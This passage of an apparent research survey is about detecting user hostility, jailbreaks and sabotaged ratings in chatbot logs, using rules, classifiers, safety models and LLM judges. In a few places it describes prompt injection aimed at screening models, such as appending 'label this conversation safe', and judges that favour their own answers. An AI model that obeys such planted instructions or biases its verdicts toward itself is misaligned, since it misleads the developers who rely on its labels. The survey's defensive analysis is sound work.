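The 13,470 cases make up 0.90% of user messages (95% confidence interval 0.82% to 0.99%), which is the audit's main estimate of how often users mistreated the chatbot. The interval is probably too narrow, because many flagged messages are copies of each other and the calculation treats them as independent.

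Jailbreaks and sexual pressure, rather than anger, make up most of the 0.90%, at about 0.35% and 0.32% of messages. Multiplying the match rates for profanity, insults and threats by their precision gives only about 0.13% of messages, or roughly one in 800. The harassment flags add some insults that the patterns missed, but open hostility was still rare on this site.

The recall figure of one in six also needs care because the audits used different criteria. For the harassment flags, the judge decided whether the message attacked or coerced the chatbot. For the word patterns, it decided whether the user had done what the category describes, so it counted genuine jailbreaks and demands for explicit role-play, which a harassment classifier isn't designed to find. For swearing, insults and threats alone, the category figures imply fewer than 2,000 genuine word-pattern matches, some of which the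 harassment flags also caught. On that rough basis, the flags would find about half of the known cases, but precision would not improve because most of the deleted messages would still be about something else.

Earlier research on similar traffic confirms that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on what it is supposed to find. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages to Vicuna, one of the chatbots in LMSYS-Chat-1M, using software to screen out clearly harmless ones, and found that 7.1% were toxic. On the messages that people had labelled, 84% of those flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool were toxic (its precision), but it flagged only 12% of the toxic messages (its recall). Precision was high because Lin and colleagues counted toxic language whoever it was aimed at, but recall was low even under that broad definition.

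Training on chatbot conversations helped. A small classifier trained on half of Lin and colleagues' examples reached a precision of 76% and a recall of 69% on the other half. Identifying the target of abuse is harder than detecting the abuse. Cercas Curry and colleagues trained a similar classifier that scored 89 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall when separating abusive from harmless messages, but 33 when identifying whether the target was the chatbot, another person or a group.

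Moderation scores don't identify whom a hostile message is aimed at, though some research treats them as if they do. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, used scores from OpenAI's moderation tool to conclude that users harass chatbots and usually start the harmful exchanges. The scores can show who first wrote harmful text, but not whether a user was attacking the chatbot or starting a violent or sexual role-play with it.

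### How far to trust the count

One of the audit's three authors relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's answers. The author and the judge agreed on 91% of the profanity matches, on all 22 messages with only a harassment flag, and on 83% of the messages that both detectors had flagged. Profanity was the only word-pattern category in this check. Nobody tested the judge on jailbreaks or sexual pressure, which contribute most to the 0.90%.

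The judge also received only the first 600 characters of each message, which in 13% of the items cut off the words that had triggered the match. Excluding those items raises the estimate slightly, to 0.94%.

Missed cases are a bigger uncertainty. The same author read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four (13.8%, with a confidence interval from 5.5% to 30.6%) that should have counted, all of them sexual or role-play pressure or other requests for content. If even 5.5% of all the unflagged messages should have counted, the detectors would have missed more than 75,000 cases, several times as many as they found. The sample is too small to support that projection, and it came from one small part of the collection. But it does mean that the filter's overall recall could be lower than the one in six measured on known cases.

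### Why some models receive more abuse

The share of conversations flagged for harassment ranged from 0.54% for Anthropic's claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. To test whether fastchat-t5-3b provoked its users, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's first message, written before the model had replied, from later messages.

Flag rates varied far more for first messages, from 0.20% to 7.03% (about 36-fold), than for messages sent after an answer, from 0.34% to 2.26% (less than sevenfold). Removing repeated opening prompts reduced the first range to about 15-fold, still much wider than the second. Most of the difference therefore reflects who uses a model and what they want from it. People who want forbidden text may choose a model with weaker safety training.

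The comparison has two weaknesses. The collection doesn't record which conversations came from anonymous side-by-side battles, where users could not choose the model, so it is unclear how users were matched with models. The rates are also based on harassment flags, most of which mark something other than an attack on the chatbot, so a good part of the 13-fold range may come from differences in how often people asked for offensive text.

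So a rise in flags after a new release doesn't by itself show that the model is annoying people, because it may have attracted different users.

### Apologies, insults and jailbreaks

Hostility also varies with what the chatbot has just said. Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. After an apology, 3.16% of user messages matched a hostile word pattern, compared with 1.66% after other answers.

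They expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a ratio of 1 would mean that apologies made no difference:

$$\frac{0.0316/0.9684}{0.0166/0.9834}\approx 1.9$$

The ratio was 1.56 after adjusting for refusals, answer length, position in the conversation and other factors. It was 2.19 when hostility was measured by harassment flags. Much of the association came from users who were already hostile, and accounting for the user's previous message reduced the two ratios to 1.25 and 1.64.

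The word patterns could have produced part of the link on their own, because the demand category includes phrases such as "stop apologizing". When Zeng and colleagues dropped that category, along with profanity and identity hate, the ratio was 1.69, so such phrases do not explain the result.

Users probably get angry for reasons other than the apology itself. In a sample of genuine apologies, the judge found that 57% came with a refusal or without a real answer. A user who asks for working code and gets only an apology has reason to be annoyed. Hard questions could also lead to both the apology and the anger. The link between apologies and anger remained when Zeng and colleagues excluded refusals, and also when they excluded conversations with jailbreaks, but only an experiment that varied the apologies could establish the cause.

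Models that apologised more often received fewer hostile follow-ups, even though hostility within conversations was more common after an apology. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these models had more safety training and attracted calmer users. Looking only at averages per model might therefore mislead someone into thinking that more apologies would calm people down.

Jailbreaks and insults also tend to come at different points in a conversation. Patterns for jailbreaks, demands and false authority matched 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second ones, then rose to 0.74% by the twelfth. Many people evidently arrived with a prompt they had prepared. Matches for profanity, insults, threats and identity hate rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth ones. This rise also appeared among conversations that all lasted at least twelve messages, so angry people staying longer does not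 fully explain it. Zeng and colleagues interpret the rise as growing frustration. Since only 11.5% of the profanity matches were genuine, some of the rise could instead come from long role-plays that became cruder.

### Using the findings to clean training data

Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers remove duplicates and then screen opening messages, which they consider an efficient way to filter training data. They did not train a model on the result, but their figures show how much each step could do.

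Exact copies made up 37.4% of flagged messages. The jailbreak patterns' 6,403 matches included only 2,199 different texts, and one template appeared 191 times. A developer can remove such copies without deciding whether they are hostile.

Opening messages made up 52% of all user messages. At the reported rates, they contained about two thirds of the harassment flags and 60% of the word-pattern matches. Screening only opening messages would save nearly half the work but miss at least a third of the flagged material. Much of the missed material would be complaints made later in the conversation, which a developer may want to keep for the corrections they contain.

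Zeng and colleagues also advise developers to treat a chatbot's apology without a real answer as a sign that the answer needs improving. If a user swears after such an apology and the developer deletes only the user's message, the bad answer stays in the training data.

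## How do classifiers and language models sort conversations?

Developers can sort logs with fixed rules, moderation classifiers, safety models that read a written policy, or general language models that act as judges. Rules cost almost nothing but check only surface features. A language model judge can consider a whole conversation but costs much more per log. OpenAI has described how it combines such tools to check content in its live products, but that description does not cover how it selects training data.

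### Rules

A rule tests something software can measure without interpreting the text. A length rule drops logs that are too short to contain a request or too long for the model that will process them, and a language rule keeps only logs in the languages a project needs. Software finds exact duplicates by converting each text into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and comparing the codes. It finds near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

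Rules can also find scripted accounts, which send the same template over and over. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) built a detector for them in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a study of how well chatbots adapt to individual users. They grouped English conversations from WildChat by scrambled internet address into 98,334 approximate users. The detector cut each user's messages into overlapping windows of 120 characters and computed a hash for each window. It marked a user as scripted if the same window appeared in at least eight messages, or in at least five when coverage exceeded 40%.

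The detector removed 5,777 accounts, about 6%. Zhang and colleagues then kept only users with at least three conversations and more than 15 messages, so that each had enough history to study. This cut the remaining 92,557 users to 16,573.

Such rules don't identify why a text repeats. A furious user who pastes the same complaint eight times looks like a script, and so do several people in an office who share an internet address and a template.

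### Moderation classifiers

To build a moderation classifier, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under the developer's policy, and a model learns to reproduce their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the examples. The developer has to retrain the classifier when the policy changes, but the finished classifier is fast and uses little compute.

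The classifier gives each message a score per category, usually between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold, and any score above it produces a flag. Suppose a user writes "I'll kill you if this code fails again", and the classifier gives the message 0.62 for harassment and 0.41 for violence. A threshold of 0.5 produces only a harassment flag, 0.4 produces both flags, and 0.7 produces neither.

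A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of harassment only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 62 of every 100 messages with that score are harassment. Calibration can fail on text unlike the training examples, so a developer should check a threshold against labelled samples of its own traffic. The developer can also use more than one threshold, such as a low one for sending logs to a further check and a high one for excluding them immediately.

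Changing the threshold can't fix a category that doesn't match what the developer wants to find, as with the harassment flags that Zeng and colleagues checked.

### Safety models that read a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. Each model takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. In principle, the developer could write "flag insults aimed at the chatbot, but not insults that the user requests for a story".

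OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, was correct 43.2% of the time, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%.

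On ToxicChat, the collection of labelled chatbot messages from 2023, OpenAI reported the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The larger model scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. The small classifier that Lin and colleagues had trained on ToxicChat had a precision of 76% and a recall of 69%, which gives a score of about 72%. These scores don't show whether the newer models can recognise directed hostility, because toxic language counts in ToxicChat no matter who it is aimed at.

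Newer models of this kind are smaller and faster. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety model with 3 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card. The developer writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The model doesn't write out any reasoning. Software reads the probabilities that it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and turns them into a score:

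$$s=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.60, the score is 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33. That is below the 0.5 threshold Mistral used in its tests, but a developer who wanted higher recall could lower the threshold to 0.3.

Mistral trained Shieldstral 1.0 3B partly on pairs of similar policies, with texts that break one policy but not the other. This training might help the model distinguish an insult to the chatbot from a request for an insulting joke, though Mistral does not report testing this. The model's documentation, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives it an F1 score of 84.1% on ToxicChat, higher than the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. On OpenAI's own moderation test, Shieldstral scored lower than that version (81.4% against 84.0%). The documentation also warns that Shieldstral's reliability varies between languages.

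OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works by reading a policy, and that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to run easily on everything. Performance also varies with the test. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a similar model for checking the behaviour of AI agents was 89% accurate on one benchmark and 72% accurate on another.

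A hostile user may also write instructions to the screening model, such as "label this conversation safe" at the end of a message. AdaGuard therefore receives the policy as a trusted instruction and the conversation as untrusted text between markers. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such models, also gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy and the conversation through separate channels. This separation does not guarantee that a model will ignore a user's instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.73 and the smaller one 0.51, where 1 would mean resisting every attempt. Those tests used the models as chatbots, so the rates for sorting logs could differ.

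### A language-model judge with a rubric

To use a language model as a judge, a program puts the conversation into a prompt with a rubric (the written criteria), then reads the label or score that the model returns in a fixed format.

Zhang and colleagues published the prompt they used to score WildChat users from 0 to 1, with reasons, on how far each user treats the chatbot as a conversational assistant. Under the prompt, users should usually score below 0.4 if they send near-identical templates across many conversations, seek explicit or toxic content without wanting real help, or try only to get round the safety rules. Zhang and colleagues excluded users who scored below 0.6, but they do not say how many that was where they describe the filter.

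The prompt does not mention rudeness, so a user who swears while seeking real help should pass. It also instructs the judge to base its score only on the user's messages, which prevents a chatbot's refusal from making an innocent user look suspicious. This restriction would not work for detecting sabotage, because a judge can't tell whether a complaint is false without reading the chatbot's answer.

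A rubric for sorting hostile logs would therefore need to cover both sides of the conversation. The following one is an illustration, not any company's actual rubric. The judge answers each question with yes, no or unclear:

1. Does the user ask for something that the chatbot could reasonably do or answer?
2. Does the user insult, threaten or abuse the chatbot in their own voice? Ignore fiction, quotations and code.
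3. Does the user explain what was wrong with an answer, or what they wanted instead?
4. Does the user press the chatbot to drop its rules, or ask for content that the rules forbid?
5. Does the user call a clearly correct answer wrong, or a clearly wrong answer correct, in words or through a rating?

A program then uses the first row that fits:

| Answers | Group | What happens to the log |
|---|---|---|
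| Yes to 4 | Rule-breaking | Goes to safety review and stays out of general training |
| Yes to 5 | Possible sabotage | The developer sets the rating aside and checks the user's other conversations |
| Yes to 1 and 2 | Rude user with a real request | Remains available for training; if 3 is also yes, the complaint can serve as a correction |
| No to 1, yes to 2 | Empty abuse | Stays out of general training, but may help train a safety classifier |
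| Any other combination of yes and no | Ordinary conversation | Moves on to the next check |

If an answer is unclear, a person reads the log. If a user swore because the chatbot had scrambled a list of names, the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 would be yes, and the log would remain available. A log in which someone wrote "trash" twenty times and nothing else would be classed as empty abuse. A polite jailbreak would count as rule-breaking even though it contains no insult.

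Question 5 is the least reliable because a single conversation doesn't show whether a mistake is honest or deliberate, and the judge may be wrong about the facts. Developers therefore need to check the labels against other users and other evidence.

The rubric uses yes/no questions because judges seem to agree more on narrow questions than on overall scores. In *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different companies ranked 16 models by their answers to real requests in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, the two who differed most gave only 7 models the same rank. That number rose to 14 when the judges answered yes/no questions about each answer, and to 16 after the team removed about a third of the 12,920 questions, including those that every model passed.

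That final agreement may be partly due to the team choosing the questions with the same judges and models, but most of the improvement came before this step. The judges still differed on individual verdicts, with all three giving the same answer in 87.6% of cases before the team removed any questions.

### Why developers run screens in sequence

Hostile conversations are rare, so even an accurate screen flags many harmless ones. If 10,000 of a million conversations are hostile, a screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9,000 hostile conversations and 49,500 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the flagged conversations would be hostile.

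Suppose a second screen with the same error rates reads only those 58,500 conversations, and its errors are independent of the first screen's, so a mistake by one makes the same mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The second screen flags 8,100 of the 9,000 hostile conversations and 2,475 (5%) of the 49,500 harmless ones. That leaves 10,575 flagged conversations with a precision of 77%, but the two screens together have missed 1,900 hostile ones.

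The independence assumption matters a great deal. If both screens mistake swearing in fiction for abuse, for example, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. The table also shows what happens if the first screen is more sensitive:

| Assumed screens | Flagged at the end | Precision | Hostile conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen alone | 58,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
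| Both, with independent errors | 10,575 | 77% | 1,900 |
| Both, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 22,950 | 35% | 1,900 |
| First screen catches 98% and wrongly flags 15%; the second is unchanged and independent | 16,245 | 54% | 1,180 |

Using the screens in sequence also saves money. If the second screen costs one cent per conversation, checking the 58,500 flagged ones costs $585, compared with $10,000 for the full million. A more sensitive first screen flags 158,300 conversations, which raises the cost to $1,583 but misses fewer hostile ones.

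In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out content on the topic, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

Tests on real posts confirm that precision is much lower when harmful posts are rare. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave four general models the written policy of the social network Bluesky. People judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts to be harmful, and the models' precision on this sample ranged from 31% to 55%. In a set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% were harmful, and each model's precision was 87% or 88%.

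Besides rarity, another probable cause is that the harmful posts in the random sample were harder to recognise. The models caught 58% to 67% of them, compared with at least 96% in the other set. The random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so its percentages are rough. By contrast, all of the flags from Bluesky's own system in the random sample were correct, but it caught only 12% of the harmful posts.

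Malaquias Junior and colleagues documented a longer sequence when they selected the conversations for Prosa from a newer, larger release of WildChat. They ran the cheap rules first:

| Filter | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| WildChat release | 3.2 million |
| Portuguese, from Brazil, at most five turns, one per internet address, no redaction marker | 3,889 |
| Between 50 and 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,537 |
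| Near-duplicates removed | 2,097 |
| At least medium difficulty, according to at least one of two models | 1,420 |
| Recognisable topic | 1,399 |
| Clear request | 1,355 |
| Random sample | 1,000 |

Rules removed more than 99.9% of the conversations, leaving only 2,097 for the language models. The check for a clear request, which comes closest to a screen for empty messages, removed 44.

We can learn little from this about hostile users, because the WildChat release already contained only conversations that its makers considered non-toxic. The filters are also better for building a test of models than a training set. Malaquias Junior and colleagues dropped about a third of the remaining conversations as too easy, but a developer who wants a chatbot to handle everyday requests may need to train on those conversations.

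### How judges go wrong

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a judge model's ratings. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 versions of a judging prompt with the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or the role it gave the judge moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

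Results for harassment did not vary at all, but this is little reassurance because there were only 25 such requests and the judge rated every answer to them harmless. The study also had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording was most accurate.

Judges may also fail to apply the rubric they receive. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 models judge user prompts under altered policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe, including neutral requests for information. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts but changed only about 5%. The judges were about as accurate with the original policy as with no policy. They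 apparently relied on what they had learned about safety in training.

The labels were part of the problem. When Alloula and colleagues asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well. A developer who wants to keep rude but useful conversations might therefore get better results by asking plain questions and having a program assign labels such as "abuse" afterwards. Alloula and colleagues did not test this approach.

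Majumdar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about written policies. Adding detailed rules to short descriptions of Bluesky's categories roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. The two results are compatible. In the Bluesky tests, 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same whichever version of the policy it received, but when harmful posts are rare, changing a few percent of verdicts can remove many false alarms. The models also seemed to use the policy selectively. When asked to cite the rules behind their verdicts, two models each cited only about half of the 177 rules.

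LLM judges disagree more when the criteria are less obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance. The share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81%, depending on the judge. For requests about violence and similar harms, every judge rated fewer than 10% safe. By analogy, judges may agree more often on whether a message is an open threat than on whether an angry user has a genuine request.

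Language affects the verdicts too. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated 419 comparisons between two answers into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts, and all four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese. When the two answers were translations of each other, the judges usually called a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they did not simply favour English answers. Some translations may have changed the quality of an answer, but excluding the 19 most doubtful items made little difference.

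Fu and Liu (2025) found more serious inconsistency in a wider study of five judges across 25 languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that the study measured an average agreement (kappa) of about 0.3. Agreement was even lower in languages with little training data. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites separate evidence that judges rate more leniently in these languages, so a single threshold could let more bad material through in one language than in another.

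Models acting as judges sometimes favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down and three showed no measurable bias either way. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), some earlier studies overstated the problem because they did not separate bias from cases where a model's own answer was better.

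The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to measure it for the judge it uses. The risk is greatest when the judge also wrote the answers in the logs. Under the sample rubric, a judge that overrated its own answer could label a justified complaint as sabotage.

Several judges can make the same mistake, so using more than one doesn't catch every error. Zhang and colleagues asked people and language models which facts about a user should influence the answer to a new request. People considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models considered 40% to 60% relevant. The models agreed strongly with one another but not with the people.

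In the same study, a small classifier trained on a modest set of human labels was better than every prompted judge at finding unsupported claims about users, with an F1 score of 0.73 against 0.63 for the best judge.

### Dialect bias

Human labels can have their own biases, as early research on toxicity classifiers showed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that widely used hate speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

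Researchers later traced part of the bias to the people who labeled the data. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, still scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in reward models, which matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language and often scored the mainstream English version higher.

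None of these studies measured how often a developer's filter removes conversations in a dialect, and people may write to a chatbot differently from how they write on Twitter. But if a filter shares the bias, a sequence of screens can make it worse. Suppose two screens each wrongly flag 5% of harmless conversations in general and 10% of those in one dialect, with independent errors within each group. Then 0.25% of harmless conversations in general and 1% of those in the dialect will be wrongly flagged by both screens, so the dialect's error rate rises from twice the general rate to four times. To detect this, a developer could have speakers of the dialect label a sample of the conversations its filters removed.

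## How are wrong labels and saboteurs found?

A mislabelled conversation has the wrong rating or category, whether by mistake or on purpose. People who mean no harm produce many of them. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, and identified six sources of unreliable feedback. One was simple mislabelling, and another was a rating form with no "both are bad" option, so people who disliked both answers had to pick one more or less at random.

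A sincere rating can also be wrong from the developer's point of view. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real log in which a user praised the chatbot for an answer that broke its rules. Training on that praise would teach a model to break the rules more often.

### How many labels are wrong?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to estimate the share of wrong labels in five public collections of rated answers. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

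| Collection | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A flagged label looks suspicious but may still be correct. The two highest figures may be inflated. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 comparisons in its training set, but Pan and colleagues counted twice as many samples, so they apparently treated each answer separately. That could make a good answer look mislabelled if it lost to a slightly better one.

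A developer can estimate the error rate more directly by relabelling a sample. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. For a set of 10,000 ratings, that would be 500. If 60 of the new labels differed from the old ones, the estimated error rate would be 12%, plus or minus about three percentage points. This assumes that the second label is right, which is doubtful when two reasonable people could disagree.

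### Cross-checking

Relabelling a sample shows how many labels are wrong but not which ones. Developers can look for the wrong ones by cross-checking, which compares each label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that label.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer splits them into five groups (folds) of 200, trains a model on four groups, and uses it to predict the ratings in the fifth. The developer does this five times, holding out a different group each time, so that every rating has a prediction. If a user gave a thumbs-down to an answer with a predicted 95% chance of a thumbs-up, the developer has reason to doubt the rating.

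Holding out each group matters because a model can memorise wrong labels and then reproduce them. *RLTHF* (2025) instead trained a reward model on all the original labels and then looked for labels that still differed from the model's predictions. It found 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a collection of rated summaries. Pan and colleagues flagged 39% in HH-RLHF, and memorisation may explain part of the gap.

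The developer then has to decide what to do with a suspicious label. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training models on the results. The most consistent method had six public reward models vote on each pair and removed the pair if more than half of them preferred the answer that the human had rejected. They scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model:

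| Collection | No cleaning | Suspicious pairs removed | Suspicious pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped in all four collections. Flipping them (swapping the "better" and "worse" labels) made the model worse than no cleaning in three of the four. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Swapping the labels can't fix such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

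*RLTHF* reported that flipping labels helped, but it compared flipping only with leaving the labels alone. When Yeh and Li flipped HH-RLHF labels using reward models trained on that dataset, the score fell from 6.00 to 5.25, so removing suspect labels is a safer default than flipping them.

How much to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li put the best share at 20% to 30%, but in their results it ranged from 10% to 40%, depending on the collection, the method and the measure. They also had no verified labels, so they could not count how many wrong labels each method missed or how many correct ones it removed.

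Cross-checking relies on most labels being right. If enough people mislabel the same kind of message in the same way, the model learns the error and flags the correct labels as wrong.

### Helpers and trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when some wrong labels are deliberate. They worked at Meta alongside the BlenderBot 3 team, and wanted a chatbot to learn from the public without repeating what happened to Tay. They called users who give feedback in good faith "helpers" and all others, whether careless or malicious, "trolls".

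Ju and colleagues' benchmark, SafetyMix, simulates both groups. It draws on 30,000 messages, 10% of them unsafe, that paid workers wrote and labelled. Half of the messages are adversarial, meaning the workers wrote them to fool a classifier, for example by being offensive without using offensive words. Each training set has 200 messages, and each simulated user contributes about ten. The researchers trained a small classifier on the users' labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The error rates give equal weight to safe and unsafe messages.

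They tested two main kinds of filter. Example-level filtering judges each message alone and removes it if the model's prediction disagrees with the user's label. User-level filtering also considers the user's other messages. The simplest version removes every message from a user whose labels disagree with the model's predictions too often. A combined version removes all messages from the worst users, then removes individual suspicious messages from everyone else.

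The table shows the error rates when half of the users were trolls:

| Type of troll | Behaviour | No filter | Example-level | Combined | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Same, but on adversarial messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
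| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Sends only adversarial unsafe messages, all marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls, the combined filter closed most of the gap between no filter and "perfect removal", which relies on knowing who the trolls are. A real developer would not know this.

With ordinary trolls, removing whole users without checking individual messages left an error of 23%, worse than example-level filtering. These trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, and removing the users discards those messages too. This method also misses the wrong labels of any troll who stays below the limit for removal.

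Even the combined filter removed a lot of good data. In the ordinary case, it found 83% of the troll examples (its recall), but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples (its precision). When there were no trolls, it raised the error from 4% to 5%. Filtering could therefore slightly increase the error for a developer with few saboteurs.

### Why gaslight trolls beat the filters

When the trolls posted only subtle unsafe messages and marked them safe, none of the methods Ju and colleagues tried worked better than having no filter, and most made the classifier worse.

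A cross-check catches a false label only if the classifier can detect that it is false. Adversarial messages are already hard for the classifier to recognise, and in this setting the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of them. The classifier therefore tends to label the trolls' messages as safe, just as the trolls did. The trolls' other messages look equally trustworthy, so examining a user's whole record doesn't help.

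The filter can also remove the helpers' correct labels. If a tenth of the helpers' 100 messages are unsafe, the training set contains about ten correct "unsafe" labels and 100 unsafe messages marked safe. A model trained on that mixture tends to predict "safe", so the filter may remove some of the ten correct labels because they disagree with the model. Example-level filtering found only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of the examples it removed were not troll examples.

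To catch such users, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a set of subtly unsafe messages that trusted people have labelled. Ju and colleagues did not test this approach.

### Scoring a message by its author's record

Ju and colleagues also developed a softer user-level method, which scores each message instead of banning users outright. It starts with the trust in a single message, which is the probability that the cross-checking model assigns to the label the user chose. If a user marks a message safe and the model considers it 80% likely to be safe, the trust is 0.8. The method then combines this with the average trust in the same user's other messages:

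$$\text{score}=a\times(\text{trust in this message})+(1-a)\times(\text{average trust in the user's other messages})$$

The developer chooses a, which sets how much the message itself counts, and a threshold below which messages go. With a = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, two invented users would fare as follows:

| | Trust in this message | Average for the user's other messages | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
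| Troll with one plausible message | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | Removed |
| Helper with one odd message | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | Kept |

When a = 1, the user's record doesn't count and the formula becomes example-level filtering, which would keep the troll's message and remove the helper's. (The paper's text gives a = 0 for this case, which contradicts its own formula.)

This method left an error of 15% with ordinary trolls, slightly worse than the combined filter, but it did no harm when every user was a helper. It is fairer to people who make an occasional mistake, but more likely to reject a troll's correct labels. It also needs several messages from each user, because a single message provides no track record.

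### What real users did

Ju and colleagues then studied messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3 on its public website. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, meaning off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

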